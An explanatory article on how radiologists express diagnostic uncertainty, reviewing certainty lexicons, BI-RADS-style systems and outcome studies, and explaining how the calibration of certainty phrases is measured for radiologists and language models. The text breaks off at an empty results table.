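Much of the confusion arises because radiologists use "cannot exclude" for at least three different messages. Here is how a radiologist might write each of them about a pulmonary embolism:

| Message | Clearer wording |
|---|---|
| Low probability | "The arteries are well seen and look clear. Embolism is very unlikely." |
| Limit of the test | "The patient moved, so the smaller arteries are too blurred to assess." |
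| Request for action | "Please arrange an ultrasound of the legs today to look for clots." |

A radiologist might write "cannot exclude" after a clear scan or a blurred one, but the two scans change the probability very differently. If a patient had a 40% chance of an embolism before the scan, a clear view of normal arteries might lower it to 2%, while a badly blurred scan would leave it near 40%. Many of the doctors in Gunn's survey took "cannot exclude" to mean less than 25%. A clinician who reads it that way would be right to worry less after the clear scan, but not after the blurred one.

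Radiologists can often say which message they meant when asked. Diagnostic Imaging's *Saying what you mean in radiology* gives the example of a radiologist who might tell a clinician off the record that they can't exclude diverticulitis (inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall), but that if it is there, it is extremely mild and has no complications. This is far more useful than "cannot exclude diverticulitis", and the radiologist could have put it in the report.

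Even critics of hedging accept that radiologists should mention the limits of a test, and *Let's trim those overgrown hedges*, by Mirvis, counts this among the legitimate reasons to hedge. A reader who replied to Jha's article pointed out that calling a gallbladder "normal" on a CT scan would be misleading, because many gallstones don't show up on CT. Most of the equivocal ultrasounds in the torsion study also reflected a limit of the test, usually that the ovary wasn't visible. Equivocal ultrasounds made up only 4% of the examinations, whereas a warning repeated for every CT scan of the gallbladder would soon become another routine disclaimer.

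Some evidence suggests that clinicians respond to clear requests for action. In nearly 2,500 reports on PET/CT scans (often used to look for cancer) at a Dutch hospital, referring doctors followed strong, specific recommendations more often than weaker ones, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Strongly worded PET/CT reports influence follow-up* (2018). The wording may not fully explain the difference, because radiologists probably write more forcefully when a scan looks worse, and a worrying scan would prompt action anyway.

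NORCAL Group's *Ambiguous radiology report results in below the waist paralysis* describes a lawsuit in which the phrase conveyed none of the three messages clearly. A 52-year-old woman came to an emergency department with back pain so severe that she couldn't stand. The radiologist described severe wear in her spine on a CT scan, found no obvious acute abnormality and added that "a pathologic process cannot be excluded". The emergency doctor blamed arthritis and sent her home. The next day, another hospital found an abscess pressing on her spinal cord, and she never regained the use of her lower body.

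Expert witnesses criticised the radiologist for not writing "infection" and for not saying where in the spine the problem was. They disagreed about whether he had a duty to recommend an MRI, the right test for a spinal infection. Several thought that clearer wording could have prompted the emergency doctor to order one. The radiologist replied that the order for the scan had been incomplete. He said that if it had included how much pain the patient was in and that she couldn't walk, he would have been more likely to suspect an infection and would have named it in the impression.

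## Have standard lists of certainty phrases worked?

If doctors attach different probabilities to the same phrase, a hospital can choose a few phrases, define each one, and ask every radiologist to use them. Such a list is called a certainty lexicon. At least two large American hospitals have tried one, and in 2025 a panel of the American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional body for radiologists, proposed one for general use.

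The lexicons have changed how radiologists write, and at one hospital the change was large. There is much less evidence that they have helped clinicians understand reports or improved patients' treatment, mainly because few researchers have studied either question.

### Sloan Kettering's five levels

Radiologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York developed their lexicon in 2009. Panicek and Hricak (2016), in *How sure are you, doctor?*, describe the hospital's experience with it. It has five levels:

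| Phrase | Probability that the diagnosis is right |
|---|---|
| "consistent with" | over 90% |
| "suspicious for" or "probable" | about 75% |
| "possible" | about 50% |
| "less likely" | about 25% |
| "unlikely" | under 10% |

The list leaves out "likely", the hedge radiologists use most, so they have to stop using a familiar word as well as learn the list. They lose little precision, because "probable" means almost the same thing. In the Philadelphia survey by Lakhani and colleagues, which used almost the same five levels, "likely" and "probably" had nearly identical average scores (3.67 and 3.70).

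Sloan Kettering's definition of "unlikely" as less than 10% fits ordinary usage less well. The Philadelphia radiologists rated the word 1.84 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37, which implies that about 84% of them took it to mean about 25% and the rest less than 10%. A doctor used to the ordinary meaning may therefore worry more about an "unlikely" cancer than the radiologist intended.

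Sloan Kettering addresses this problem by including the lexicon in each report, since a hospital can't train every outside doctor and patient who will read its reports. The lexicon only helps readers who look at it, and it is unclear how many do.

In *Value of a standardized lexicon for reporting levels of diagnostic certainty*, Wibmer, Vargas and colleagues (2014) tested the lexicon on MRI reports for men with prostate cancer. They asked whether the cancer had grown through the capsule around the gland. This question had a definite answer because all the men later had the prostate removed, and pathologists examined it in slices.

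Before the lexicon, radiologists used 38 different terms to express their certainty about this one question in reports on 254 patients. Afterwards, they used the five levels 85.3% of the time in reports on 211 patients. In a conference poster on the same project, Wibmer, Vargas and colleagues (2014) report that in the other 15% or so, radiologists described where the tumour lay in relation to the capsule rather than going back to their old hedges, and left the reader to decide how likely it was to have broken through.

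Da Silva and colleagues say that Sloan Kettering introduced the lexicon gradually over five years and that it required "cultural adaptation", though the staff eventually broadly approved of it.

Wibmer's team also measured how well the phrases separated men whose cancer had spread through the capsule from men whose cancer had not. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.852, where 0.5 is no better than chance. This means that if one man were picked at random from each group, the man whose cancer had spread would have the phrase expressing more certainty of spread about 85% of the time, counting ties as half.

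This is a good result for the radiologists, but it doesn't show that the lexicon made them more accurate. Wibmer and colleagues describe the figure as similar to those in earlier research on prostate MRI. There is no obvious reason why a lexicon should improve accuracy, since it changes only the words radiologists use to describe a scan.

The AUC also doesn't test whether the lexicon's percentages are accurate. If the cancer had spread in only 60% of the "consistent with" cases, 40% of the "probable" cases and 20% of the "possible" cases, the phrases would still be in the right order and the AUC could still be high, but all three would overstate the likelihood of spread. The test may also be missing reports for men whose scans showed obvious spread, if they had radiotherapy instead of surgery.

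### Voluntary use in Boston

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston relied more on persuasion. A committee from across the radiology specialties drew up a certainty scale, which listed phrases to use and to avoid, and put it online. Twelve radiologists volunteered to try it for 22 weeks. Recommended phrases made up 85.8% of the certainty phrases in their impressions, compared with 80.0% in the same weeks of the previous year. The share rose significantly for eight of the twelve and fell slightly for one.

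The volunteers had little room to improve, because four out of five of their phrases were already on the recommended list. The share of recommended phrases rose only because discouraged phrases fell from about 9 to 5 per 100 reports. Recommended phrases also became rarer, falling from about 35 to 31. The volunteers may have become more willing to commit themselves, or they may have had easier cases that year. The study didn't compare them with colleagues who hadn't volunteered.

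*Adoption of a diagnostic certainty scale in abdominal imaging* (Glazer, Budiawan and colleagues, 2022) covers the next stage, from April 2019 to March 2021, when abdominal radiologists could insert the scale at the end of a report as a key for the reader. The team included Shinagare, Lacson and Khorasani, whose earlier studies had found little consistency in how radiologists use certainty phrases. Of 124,501 reports, 65.3% contained at least one certainty phrase and so could have used the key.

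One month after the launch, 3.6% of the reports with certainty phrases included the scale. By the end of the two years, 40.1% did, but most still lacked it. A report could also end with the scale and still contain a phrase that isn't on it.

The 40.1% in Boston and the 85.3% in New York measure different things, since Glazer and colleagues counted keys and Wibmer's team counted phrases about a single question. Still, part of the gap is probably because Sloan Kettering includes its lexicon in each report, whereas in Boston each radiologist had to choose to add it. The Boston effort has at least lasted. Shinagare's *Diagnostic Certainty Scale* (2021), a half-hour online course for the hospital group's radiologists and trainees, stayed open until September 2026.

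These three studies show that radiologists will adopt a standard vocabulary, which is necessary for a lexicon to work but not enough. None of them measured whether clinicians understood the reports better.

The teaching sessions in Karachi also included a recommended certainty scale, along with general advice on writing reports. Zafar and colleagues describe a significant increase in high-certainty phrases afterwards, but their counts don't really support this. These phrases became slightly rarer per report, going from 23 in 40 reports before the first session to 19 in 50 after it and 26 in 50 after the second. Their share of all certainty phrases rose from 28% to 46% only because the use of weaker phrases fell faster.

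The categories in that study also show how arbitrary a lexicon can be. Zafar's team counted "may represent" as intermediate certainty and "may be" as low certainty, a distinction few readers would notice. The Philadelphia radiologists put both "may represent" and "maybe" near 50%.

### A national proposal

When hospitals use their own lexicons, a doctor who receives reports from two hospitals may have to learn two sets of definitions. A national scale would avoid this, and an expert panel of the ACR's Commission on Quality and Safety, with Shinagare as lead author, set out possible frameworks in 2025. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* (Waite, Brady and colleagues, 2026) reports that the terms in the panel's "2025 Certainty Scale" include "very likely" for a probability over 95%, "equivocal" for 25% to 75%, and "unlikely" for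 a low probability.

"Equivocal" covers what Sloan Kettering divides into "probable", "possible" and "less likely". Separating "possible" from "less likely" gains little if readers can't reliably tell them apart. Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues, who also favour a single middle level, cite research in which doctors varied widely in how they interpreted and grouped the middle levels of five-level scales.

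But a broad category discards information the radiologist may have. Suppose a surgeon will operate if the probability of appendicitis is above 60% and will otherwise watch the patient overnight. If radiologists write "equivocal" for both a 70% and a 30% probability, the surgeon has to treat the two patients alike unless something else distinguishes them.

Waite and colleagues report that the panel believes universal adoption would reduce errors caused by misunderstanding. But adoption has been slow. In October 2026, 17 years after Sloan Kettering developed its lexicon, McCoubrie wrote that standard lexicons were "not in widespread use". The academic task force behind the review by DeSimone and colleagues still listed standardised reports among its proposals in June.

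McCoubrie isn't especially keen to see this change. He prefers radiologists to explain their doubt in ordinary sentences, as they would to a colleague in a meeting, and to invite the clinician to discuss it. Radiologists can use sentences to explain why they are unsure, which they can't do with a lexicon phrase. But the reader then has to guess the probability, and a busy radiologist may not take the time to write them. A radiologist could do both by writing "possible appendicitis" and then explaining the doubt.

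### Breast imaging ties words to actions

Radiologists who read breast scans already have a standard system, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which the ACR publishes. The radiologist gives each examination a numbered category. These were the main ones in the fifth edition of the manual, from 2013:

| Category | Meaning | Chance of cancer | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|
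| 0 | Incomplete | Not yet assessed | More imaging |
| 1 or 2 | Negative or benign | Essentially none | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Up to 2% | Another scan in about six months |
| 4 | Suspicious | Between 2% and 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |

BI-RADS category 4, "suspicious", covers nearly the whole range of probability, so it would work badly in an ordinary list of certainty phrases. It works in BI-RADS because a 5% chance of breast cancer and an 80% chance both justify a biopsy, so the clinician knows what to do without having to interpret the word. Radiologists can also split the category into 4A, 4B and 4C to be more precise.

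The system also has separate categories for three things radiologists use "cannot exclude" to mean. Category 3 means a low probability of cancer, category 0 means the examination was inconclusive, and category 4 or 5 means the finding needs a biopsy.

BI-RADS and similar systems for other organs link each category to particular findings in the image, so the choice of category depends less on how confident the radiologist feels. Waite and colleagues give an example from O-RADS, the system for ovaries. A radiologist who sees a simple 4 cm cyst on the ovary of a woman past menopause might be tempted to write "cancer cannot be excluded". Under O-RADS, the same cyst is category 2, "almost certainly benign", with a risk of important cancer below 0.5%. The radiologist only has to recognise the type of cyst, because each category already has a probability attached.

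Categories with stated probabilities and fairly standard next steps are also easier to check. A clinic can follow its category 3 patients and count how many turn out to have cancer. If 6% do, its radiologists are using the category too freely. One of the five sections of the latest manual (American College of Radiology, 2025) is "Auditing and Outcomes Monitoring."

A system of this kind can get useful information from an unclear scan, as research on ultrasound for appendicitis shows. In a study of 1,357 examinations, whose abstract appears on a Stanford Health Care page, the appendix wasn't visible in 52.8% of cases. Of these patients, 61 had other signs of inflammation and 655 had none. Appendicitis was present in 39.3% of the first group and 3.8% of the second. A clinician could reasonably treat the two groups very differently, but couldn't tell them apart if the radiologist wrote only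 "appendicitis cannot be excluded" for every patient.

BI-RADS has not eliminated hedging. Reiner, Siegel and colleagues (2008), in *Quantifying Diagnostic Confidence in Free-Text Mammography Reporting*, searched 141,787 reports on mammograms (breast X-rays) for phrases such as "cannot exclude". They found such phrases in 2.8% of reports on screening mammograms and 19% of reports on diagnostic mammograms, which doctors usually order because of a symptom or an earlier abnormal result. Even in categories 1 and 2, which call for routine screening, 4.3% of reports contained such a phrase. The phrase can conflict with the category by suggesting that cancer is possible, though the clinician can still rely on the category.

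It would also be hard to write a system like BI-RADS for every kind of scan. Breast imaging deals with one organ and one main question, and a biopsy often provides the answer, yet the latest BI-RADS manual has 896 pages, up from 696 in the previous edition, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *ACR Releases BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025). A CT scan for abdominal pain could reveal dozens of diseases, and McCoubrie notes that grading systems have limited application.

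### Rules against judgement in appendicitis

In the Bangkok study of 983 CT scans for suspected appendicitis, Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues also tested a set of rules based on findings, adapted from one that Leite and others published in 2005. They compared the rules with the radiologists' wording, both as first written and after two radiologists had reread the indeterminate reports. The rules were based only on the width of the appendix and the presence of three signs of inflammation, not on the radiologist's conclusion. The signs were a thickened wall, a wall that looks unusually bright after an injection of contrast dye, and streaks in the surrounding fat. One version used a key width of 6 mm and the other used 7 mm. The percentages below are the share of each group that had appendicitis.

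| Method | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 479 (0.8%) | 152 (35.5%) | 352 (95.2%) |
| Wording after rereading | 512 (1.0%) | 119 (44.5%) | 352 (95.2%) |
| Rules, 6 mm | 201 (0%) | 453 (21.4%) | 329 (90.0%) |
| Rules, 7 mm | 381 (2.1%) | 274 (32.5%) | 328 (90.2%) |

The rules left far more patients in between, 46.1% with the 6 mm version and 27.9% with the 7 mm version, compared with 15.5% for the original wording. Their positive answers were also slightly less reliable. Siriphiphatcharoen's team attributes this to the small number of features in the rules, which can't reproduce how a radiologist weighs everything in the image. The team suggests using such rules to support radiologists' judgement, not to replace it.

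The comparison is a little unfair because the rules divide the middle group into "possible" and "probable." In the 7 mm version, 19.4% of the "possible" patients had appendicitis, compared with 76.2% of the "probable" ones, so a surgeon would learn more from either label than from an indeterminate report. If "probable" counts as a yes and "possible" as a no, the 7 mm rules were right 90.2% of the time. The radiologists were right 92.4% of the time if their indeterminate reports count as a no.

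Some features of the study probably also put the rules at a disadvantage. The researchers left out one of the original criteria, that an appendix completely filled with gas is normal. Using it might have moved some patients out of the middle. They also assumed that any sign the report didn't mention was absent. For patients who didn't have surgery, the final diagnosis came from the treating doctors, who had presumably read the radiologist's report and may have been influenced by it.

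"Possible" meant less than a 20% chance of appendicitis under both versions of the rules, but it means about 50% in Sloan Kettering's lexicon. A clinician who moved between the two systems could badly misjudge a patient's risk.

The rereading is the study's best evidence for a lexicon. The two radiologists used three levels (under 10%, 10% to 90%, and over 90%) and agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.711. From the wording alone, they reclassified 33 reports as negative, and only one of those patients had appendicitis. This suggests that with the same three levels, the original radiologists could have given 32 patients without appendicitis a clearer answer, but would have missed one more case.

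That estimate is uncertain for two reasons. First, the rereaders looked only at the indeterminate reports, so the number of indeterminate reports could fall but never rise. A second reading might have exposed doubts in some of the negative and positive reports too. Second, the rereaders could use the whole report, and in some cases the findings section may have described a normal appendix even though the impression was hedged. Siriphiphatcharoen's team accepts that somebody needs to test whether radiologists would make the same choices when writing their own reports.

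The study's word list also classified some terms poorly. It counted "likely" as positive and "probable" as indeterminate, though the Philadelphia radiologists scored "likely" and "probably" almost identically. It counted "suggestive for" as positive and "concerning" as indeterminate, though they scored "concerning" slightly higher than "suggestive". It also put "probable" and "less likely" in the same group, although they are 50 points apart at Sloan Kettering.

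Grouping the words differently would have changed the size of the groups and the share of each that had appendicitis. The study gives no figures for individual words, so readers can't work out by how much. The 35.5% for indeterminate reports therefore applies to one particular list of words and doesn't show what "possible" or "equivocal" means in general.

### Does the wording change the treatment?

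Clearer wording matters most if it changes what happens to patients. Zafar and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Andrew Rosenkrantz in which the likelihood of a follow-up scan was 75% when the report's wording was "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded", and 2% when it was "benign cyst". McCoubrie cites evidence that clinicians fail to follow radiologists' recommendations in 20% to 50% of cases, and that they are more likely to follow a recommendation stated absolutely than one stated conditionally.

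Readers react to wording, but the survey doesn't show that they react wrongly. "Tumor not excluded" describes a less certain situation than "benign cyst", and some patients in that situation should have another scan. The extra scans are wasteful only if the radiologist was sure the cyst was harmless.

Studies of real patients have a related difficulty, because an unclear scan can lead to both uncertain wording and further tests. *Factors contributing to uncertainty in paediatric abdominal ultrasound reports* covers 1,006 children in an emergency department. Doctors ordered an additional CT scan for 31.0% of the children with uncertain ultrasound reports and 2.5% of those with certain ones. But the children with uncertain reports were older and heavier, and trainees had performed 65.7% of their ultrasounds, compared with 30.7% for the others. Many of their ultrasounds may have been less clear,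 in which case a CT was a sensible response to the scan and the wording made little difference.

The same difficulty affects the Bangkok team's suggestion that imprecise wording led to needless surgery. They point out that surgeons operated on 61.3% of the patients with indeterminate reports and 3.1% of those with negative reports. But the 61.3% is for patients whose reports stayed indeterminate after the rereading, and their scans looked more abnormal. The typical appendix was 8 mm wide in this group and 6 mm in the negative group. Radiologists had described streaks in the surrounding fat in 62.2% of the indeterminate group and 0.2% of the negative group, and a thickened wall in 47.1% and 0.4%. The indeterminate group also had higher white blood cell counts, a possible sign of infection. Surgeons would have operated on more of these patients whatever wording the radiologists had used.

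The number of needless operations in each group gives a better idea of how much harm vague wording could have done. Subtracting the patients with appendicitis from the patients who had surgery gives a minimum for each group:

| Group after rereading | Patients | Operations | Had appendicitis | Needless operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 512 | 16 | 5 | at least 11 |
| Indeterminate | 119 | 73 | 53 | at least 20 |
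| Positive | 352 | 344 | 335 | at least 9 |

The minimums add up to 40. They are probably close to the true numbers, because the study's overall figure for needless operations, 9.2% of 433, is also about 40.

Half of the needless operations were in the indeterminate group, but the surgeons did quite well with these patients, apparently avoiding surgery for 46 of the 66 who did not have appendicitis. A standard phrase for "I don't know" would not have given them any more information.

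The better test is the 33 patients whose reports moved to negative, but the published figures combine them with the 479 whose reports were clearly negative from the start, so the combined group's 11 needless operations could have been on patients from either set. If all 11 were on the 33 patients, a third of the people with needlessly vague reports had needless surgery, compared with none of the 479, which would strongly support the paper's suggestion. If the operations were spread evenly across the combined group, fewer than one of the 33 would have had needless surgery, and the suggestion would have almost no support.

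Researchers could learn more by comparing patients' treatment before and after a hospital changes its reports. Bisset, Lopez and Brandt were among the developers of the Appy-Score, a risk scale and report template for ultrasound scans of children with suspected appendicitis. They wanted to make communication between doctors more consistent, and tested how well the score sorted children by risk. According to Applied Radiology's *The Appy-Score*, the developers considered the project a success and began work on similar templates for other diseases, but were still studying how the score affects other processes in the emergency department. Sorting children by risk is useful, but the test doesn't show that the new wording changed their treatment.

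A lexicon also can't remove doubt that comes from the image. Cuna, Rathore and colleagues (2024), in *Degree of Uncertainty in Reporting Imaging Findings for Necrotizing Enterocolitis*, studied reports on 16 premature babies with a suspected bowel disease that can be fatal. They scored the uncertainty in each report from 1 (least) to 4 (most). The median score for whether there was gas in the bowel wall, an important sign of the disease, was 3 for X-rays and 1 for ultrasound.

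The hospital encouraged radiologists to use a standard template for both kinds of scan. Radiologists used it more often for ultrasound, which may explain some of the difference. But X-ray reports were no more certain after a baby had had an ultrasound than before, and the radiologist's experience made no difference either. Cuna and colleagues think the main reason is that X-rays show these signs poorly. They don't know whether the clearer ultrasound reports helped the babies, because the original trial, which found no difference in outcomes, was too small to detect one.

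## How can a word such as "likely" be checked against outcomes?

Surveys can show what doctors take "likely" to mean, but not whether radiologists who write it are right as often as the word implies. Checking that requires collecting many reports that use the word, finding out what the patients had, and calculating how often the diagnosis described as likely was correct.

A crude check is whether hedged interpretations tend to be wrong and confident ones right. *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of more than 100,000 written interpretations of chest X-rays, counts an interpretation as consistent if it is confident and agrees with the original radiology report, or hedged and disagrees with it. Only 54.3% were consistent. If 75 of a radiologist's 100 "likely" diagnoses are true, the word is well chosen, but this check would mark those 75 as inconsistent.

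A better check compares how often diagnoses described with a phrase are true with the probability that the phrase conveys. Peiqi Wang, a graduate student at MIT, and colleagues developed a way to do this in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper. Their measure is a version of expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and how often the claims made with that confidence are true. They applied it to both radiologists and language models.

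### Expected calibration error

Suppose a radiologist writes "likely" about 100 diagnoses and "possible" about another 100, and that the two phrases stand for 75% and 50%.

| Phrase | Stated probability | Cases | True | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "likely" | 75% | 100 | 60 | 15 points |
| "possible" | 50% | 100 | 55 | 5 points |

Each phrase covers half of the cases, so each gap gets a weight of one half:

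ECE = (0.5 × 0.15) + (0.5 × 0.05) = 0.10

The radiologist's stated confidence is off by 10 percentage points on average, but ECE doesn't show in which direction. This radiologist is overconfident with "likely" and underconfident with "possible", and the two gaps add up instead of cancelling out. To see the direction, researchers draw a reliability diagram, with stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of true cases on the vertical axis. The curve follows the diagonal if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, falls below it where the forecaster is overconfident, and rises above it where the forecaster is underconfident.

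If a forecaster uses many different percentages, researchers first group them into bins, such as 70% to 80%, and the choice of bins affects the result. If both phrases in the example shared one wide bin, the average stated probability would be 62.5% and the share of true cases 57.5%, so the ECE would fall to 0.05 without any change in the reports. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists this sensitivity to bins as one of ECE's two main limitations for language models.

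Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't measure how well a forecaster tells cases apart. In the Bangkok study by Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues, the overall rate of appendicitis was 40%. A radiologist who wrote "40%" in every report would have had an ECE of zero, the same as one who sorted the patients as the real radiologists did and gave each group its true rate.

The Brier score does distinguish the two. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the disease is present, 0 if it isn't), so lower is better. The radiologist who always wrote "40%" would score 0.24, and the one who sorted the patients would score 0.06. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best average score only by stating the probability they believe. It is therefore worth checking alongside ECE.

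### From one number to a curve

The ECE in the example is 0.10 if "likely" means 75%, 0.06 if it means 67%, and 0.025 if it means 60%. The same radiologist's reports can therefore look poorly or well calibrated, depending on whose definition of "likely" the researcher uses.

Wang and colleagues argue that no single number correctly represents a phrase such as "high confidence". One person may use it for anything between 80% and 100%, and another for a different range. A single number also can't distinguish "exactly equal probability", which is precise, from "maybe", which is vague, because both are centred near 50%.

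They therefore represent each phrase as a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. The curve is tall and narrow if people agree on what the phrase means, and low and wide if they don't. Given the mean *m* and standard deviation *s* of people's answers in a survey, the two numbers follow from:

a + b = m(1 − m) ÷ s² − 1

a = m × (a + b)

If the answers for "likely" have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.10, then a + b is 0.1875 ÷ 0.01 − 1, or 17.75. This makes *a* about 13.3 and *b* about 4.4, or Beta(13.3, 4.4) in standard notation.

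Wang's team derived the curves for radiologists from answers that 142 radiologists gave Shinagare's group, apparently in the survey that asked which phrase they preferred for each level of certainty. For example, 4.9% chose "possibly" for a probability of 0 to 5%, 17.6% for 10% to 25%, 16.9% for 25% to 75%, and 0.7% for 75% to 90%.

These shares add up to only about 40%. That makes sense if the survey gave radiologists probabilities and asked for phrases, because most would have preferred some other phrase at each level. But then the answers show which words radiologists choose for a given probability, and the method requires the probability that a written word implies. Converting one to the other requires an assumption about how often each level of probability comes up. If radiologists see far more findings with a 10% to 25% probability than with a 25% to 75% probability, "possibly" in a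 real report will usually mean the lower range, even though the two ranges got almost equal shares in the survey.

### Spreading each case across the bins

With a single number, a "likely" case belongs to one bin. With a curve, it belongs partly to several. This is how Beta(13.3, 4.4) divides each "likely" case:

| Bin | Share of the case |
|---|---|
| under 50% | 1% |
| 50% to 60% | 7% |
| 60% to 70% | 21% |
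| 70% to 80% | 37% |
| 80% to 90% | 29% |
| over 90% | 5% |

The 100 "likely" cases in the example therefore add the equivalent of 21 cases to the 60% to 70% bin. Suppose "possible" has the wider curve Beta(2, 2), which a conference poster on the method gives for "maybe". The 100 "possible" cases then add about 14 more. Since 60% of the "likely" cases and 55% of the "possible" cases are true, about 58% of the cases in the bin are true, somewhat below the bin's range. The researcher repeats this for every bin and averages the gaps as before, giving more weight to fuller bins. Wang's team used 100 narrow bins and found that the resulting curves stayed stable when they changed the number of bins, unlike ordinary reliability diagrams.

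But spreading the cases across bins can make a calibrated radiologist look miscalibrated. Suppose a radiologist uses only "likely", and exactly 75% of those diagnoses are true. If the phrase is assigned the single number 75%, the ECE is zero. With the curve, 75% of the diagnoses in every bin are true, so the radiologist looks underconfident in the 60% to 70% bin and overconfident in the bin over 90%. The ECE is then about 0.08.

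The 0.08 measures a real problem for readers, because a clinician who reads "likely" as 92% will find the radiologist right less often than expected. But it comes from readers' disagreement about the word, so the radiologist couldn't fix it by judging scans better. The method combines errors in judging scans and differences in reading the word into one score.

Splitting cases across bins can also make a well-calibrated radiologist look miscalibrated. Suppose a radiologist uses both phrases perfectly, so that findings called "likely" are true 75% of the time and findings called "possible" are true 50% of the time. The 10% to 20% bin would contain only parts of "possible" cases, half of them true, while about 65% of the bin over 90% would be true. The reliability diagram would show underconfidence at the low end and overconfidence at the high end, even though the radiologist has neither fault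 on average.

### Correcting calibration by changing words

If a weather forecaster's 80% forecasts are too high, a computer can change each one to 70%. This doesn't work for a radiologist's phrases because, as Wang and colleagues point out, changing the curve for "maybe" from Beta(2, 2) to Beta(2, 2.2) would be meaningless to a reader. They instead change which phrase the radiologist uses.

First, they calculate how much the ECE would change if one phrase replaced another, for every pair of phrases. Then they treat the problem as one of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest total cost. The goods are the reports that contain each phrase, the destinations are the phrases that could replace it, and the change in ECE takes the place of the shipping cost. An adjustable penalty discourages plans that change the overall mix of phrases too much.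 The solution is a list of substitutions, such as changing "likely" to "maybe" in 30% of the reports that use it.

In the earlier example, with one number per phrase for simplicity, changing a random 30 of the 100 "likely" reports to "possible" would lower the ECE from 0.10 to about 0.093. Changing all 100 would lower it to 0.075, but every report would then read "possible", and clinicians would lose the little information the two phrases gave them. Wang's team similarly warns against turning every "present" into "maybe".

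Calibration in the example would improve much more if the list included a phrase that meant 60%. Replacing "likely" with that phrase in every report would cut the ECE to 0.025 and still distinguish the two groups of patients. A short list of phrases therefore limits how much this kind of correction can achieve.

A plan to change 30% of "likely" reports also doesn't specify which 30%; formally, the method picks them at random. A radiologist would do better to pick the cases they felt least sure about, but the calculation doesn't include how sure they felt about each case. Wang's team mostly avoids this problem by choosing a setting that discourages splitting up the uses of a phrase, so the plan tends to change them all together.

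### Testing radiologists

Wang and colleagues collected chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital between January and September 2023. The records covered about 70,000 patients and included 2,662 pairs of reports from scans less than 12 hours apart. They treated the X-ray report as the prediction and the CT report as the truth, because CT shows the chest in three dimensions and in more detail.

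Radiologists were generally underconfident when they used weak phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident when they used strong ones such as "likely". Spreading cases across bins can produce the same pattern by itself, so some of it may not be real. Comparing how often each phrase proved correct with the average probability it conveys would help show how much of the pattern is real.

The differences between diseases are harder to dismiss, because the same curves applied to all of them. Radiologists were underconfident about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and overconfident about infection. Individual radiologists also differed. One, whom the researchers call Bo, often wrote "may", while Christen often wrote "likely". Avinash had a calibration curve similar to Bo's but a worse score, presumably because he used the less accurate phrases more often.

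The method's advice was to replace "absent" with "may" for atelectasis, and to replace "present" and "likely" with "may" for oedema (fluid in the lungs). A figure caption has "present" instead of "absent" for atelectasis, but replacing "present" with "may" there would make underconfidence worse. Wang's team worked out these substitutions on half of the reports and tested them on the other half, where the changes improved both calibration and the Brier score.

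CT often found atelectasis that the X-ray report had called absent, so the atelectasis advice would make radiologists hedge where they now give a clear negative. But some of these cases may have been small areas of collapse that an X-ray can't show and that hardly matter to the patient. If radiologists wrote "may" in every report that now gives a clear negative, the word could become a routine disclaimer like "cannot exclude". Wang's team accepts that rewording can't fully fix this part of the curve. A full fix would need a reader who is better at detecting when atelectasis is absent.

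### Weaknesses in the radiology evidence

The CT reports that served as the truth also contain hedges. Wang's team counted a hedged finding as partly true, using the share of the phrase's curve above 50%. On the poster's curve, a CT report of "maybe pneumonia" counts as half a case of pneumonia, which is reasonable. But with the Beta(13.3, 4.4) curve, about 99% of which is above 50%, "likely pneumonia" would count as 99% of a case, although the phrase is supposed to be right only 75% of the time. This could make the X-ray reports seem more accurate than they were and hide some overconfidence. Interpreting the CT hedges with the same survey curves is also circular, because the study is meant to test how well radiologists' phrases match reality.

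A language model, Llama 3 8B, extracted each disease and its certainty phrase from the reports. In a hand-labelled sample of about 150 reports, it was right for 97.0% of the labels from X-ray reports and 91.2% of those from CT reports. If the errors are independent, about one in nine pairs of X-ray and CT labels contains a mistake. The true error rate is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers used the same sample to refine the extraction. Random mistakes would tend to make confident phrases look less reliable than they are.

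The patients were also atypical. Doctors often order a CT scan because an X-ray was inconclusive, and a patient with obvious pneumonia may never need one. "Likely pneumonia" could therefore be right less often among the 2,662 pairs than among all patients whose X-ray reports contain the phrase.

In the Bangkok study, Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues checked the readings against surgery, pathology and the diagnosis at discharge, which is a firmer standard, though not a fully independent one. After the rereading, the actual rate of appendicitis was within the stated range in all three groups (under 10%, 10% to 90%, and over 90%). The middle range is too wide to be much of a test, but the two outer groups are good evidence that radiologists can be well calibrated when the scan suits the question. The faults in the Boston chest X-ray reports may not apply to other scans.

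Nobody has shown that radiologists can follow the advice. The improvement in Boston came from a computer that swapped phrases in existing reports. According to the MIT News article *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists' diagnostic reports*, the researchers wanted to study whether radiologists would accept such suggestions and could adjust their wording in practice. Even if they did, the improvement might not last. If radiologists began writing "may" for cases they used to call "likely", clinicians might learn to read "may" as a stronger word, and the researchers would have to fit its curve again.

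### Testing language models

To test language models, Wang and colleagues used 1,000 science exam questions from the SciQ collection and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which are designed to elicit popular misconceptions. The models had to give a short answer to each question and choose one of 12 phrases, from "impossible" to "definitely", to describe how likely that answer was to be right. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then judged whether each answer matched the correct one.

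The table shows the ECE for the study's larger models before and after the phrase substitutions. To compare their method with older ones, the researchers reduced each phrase to the average of its curve.

| Model | SciQ before | SciQ after | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
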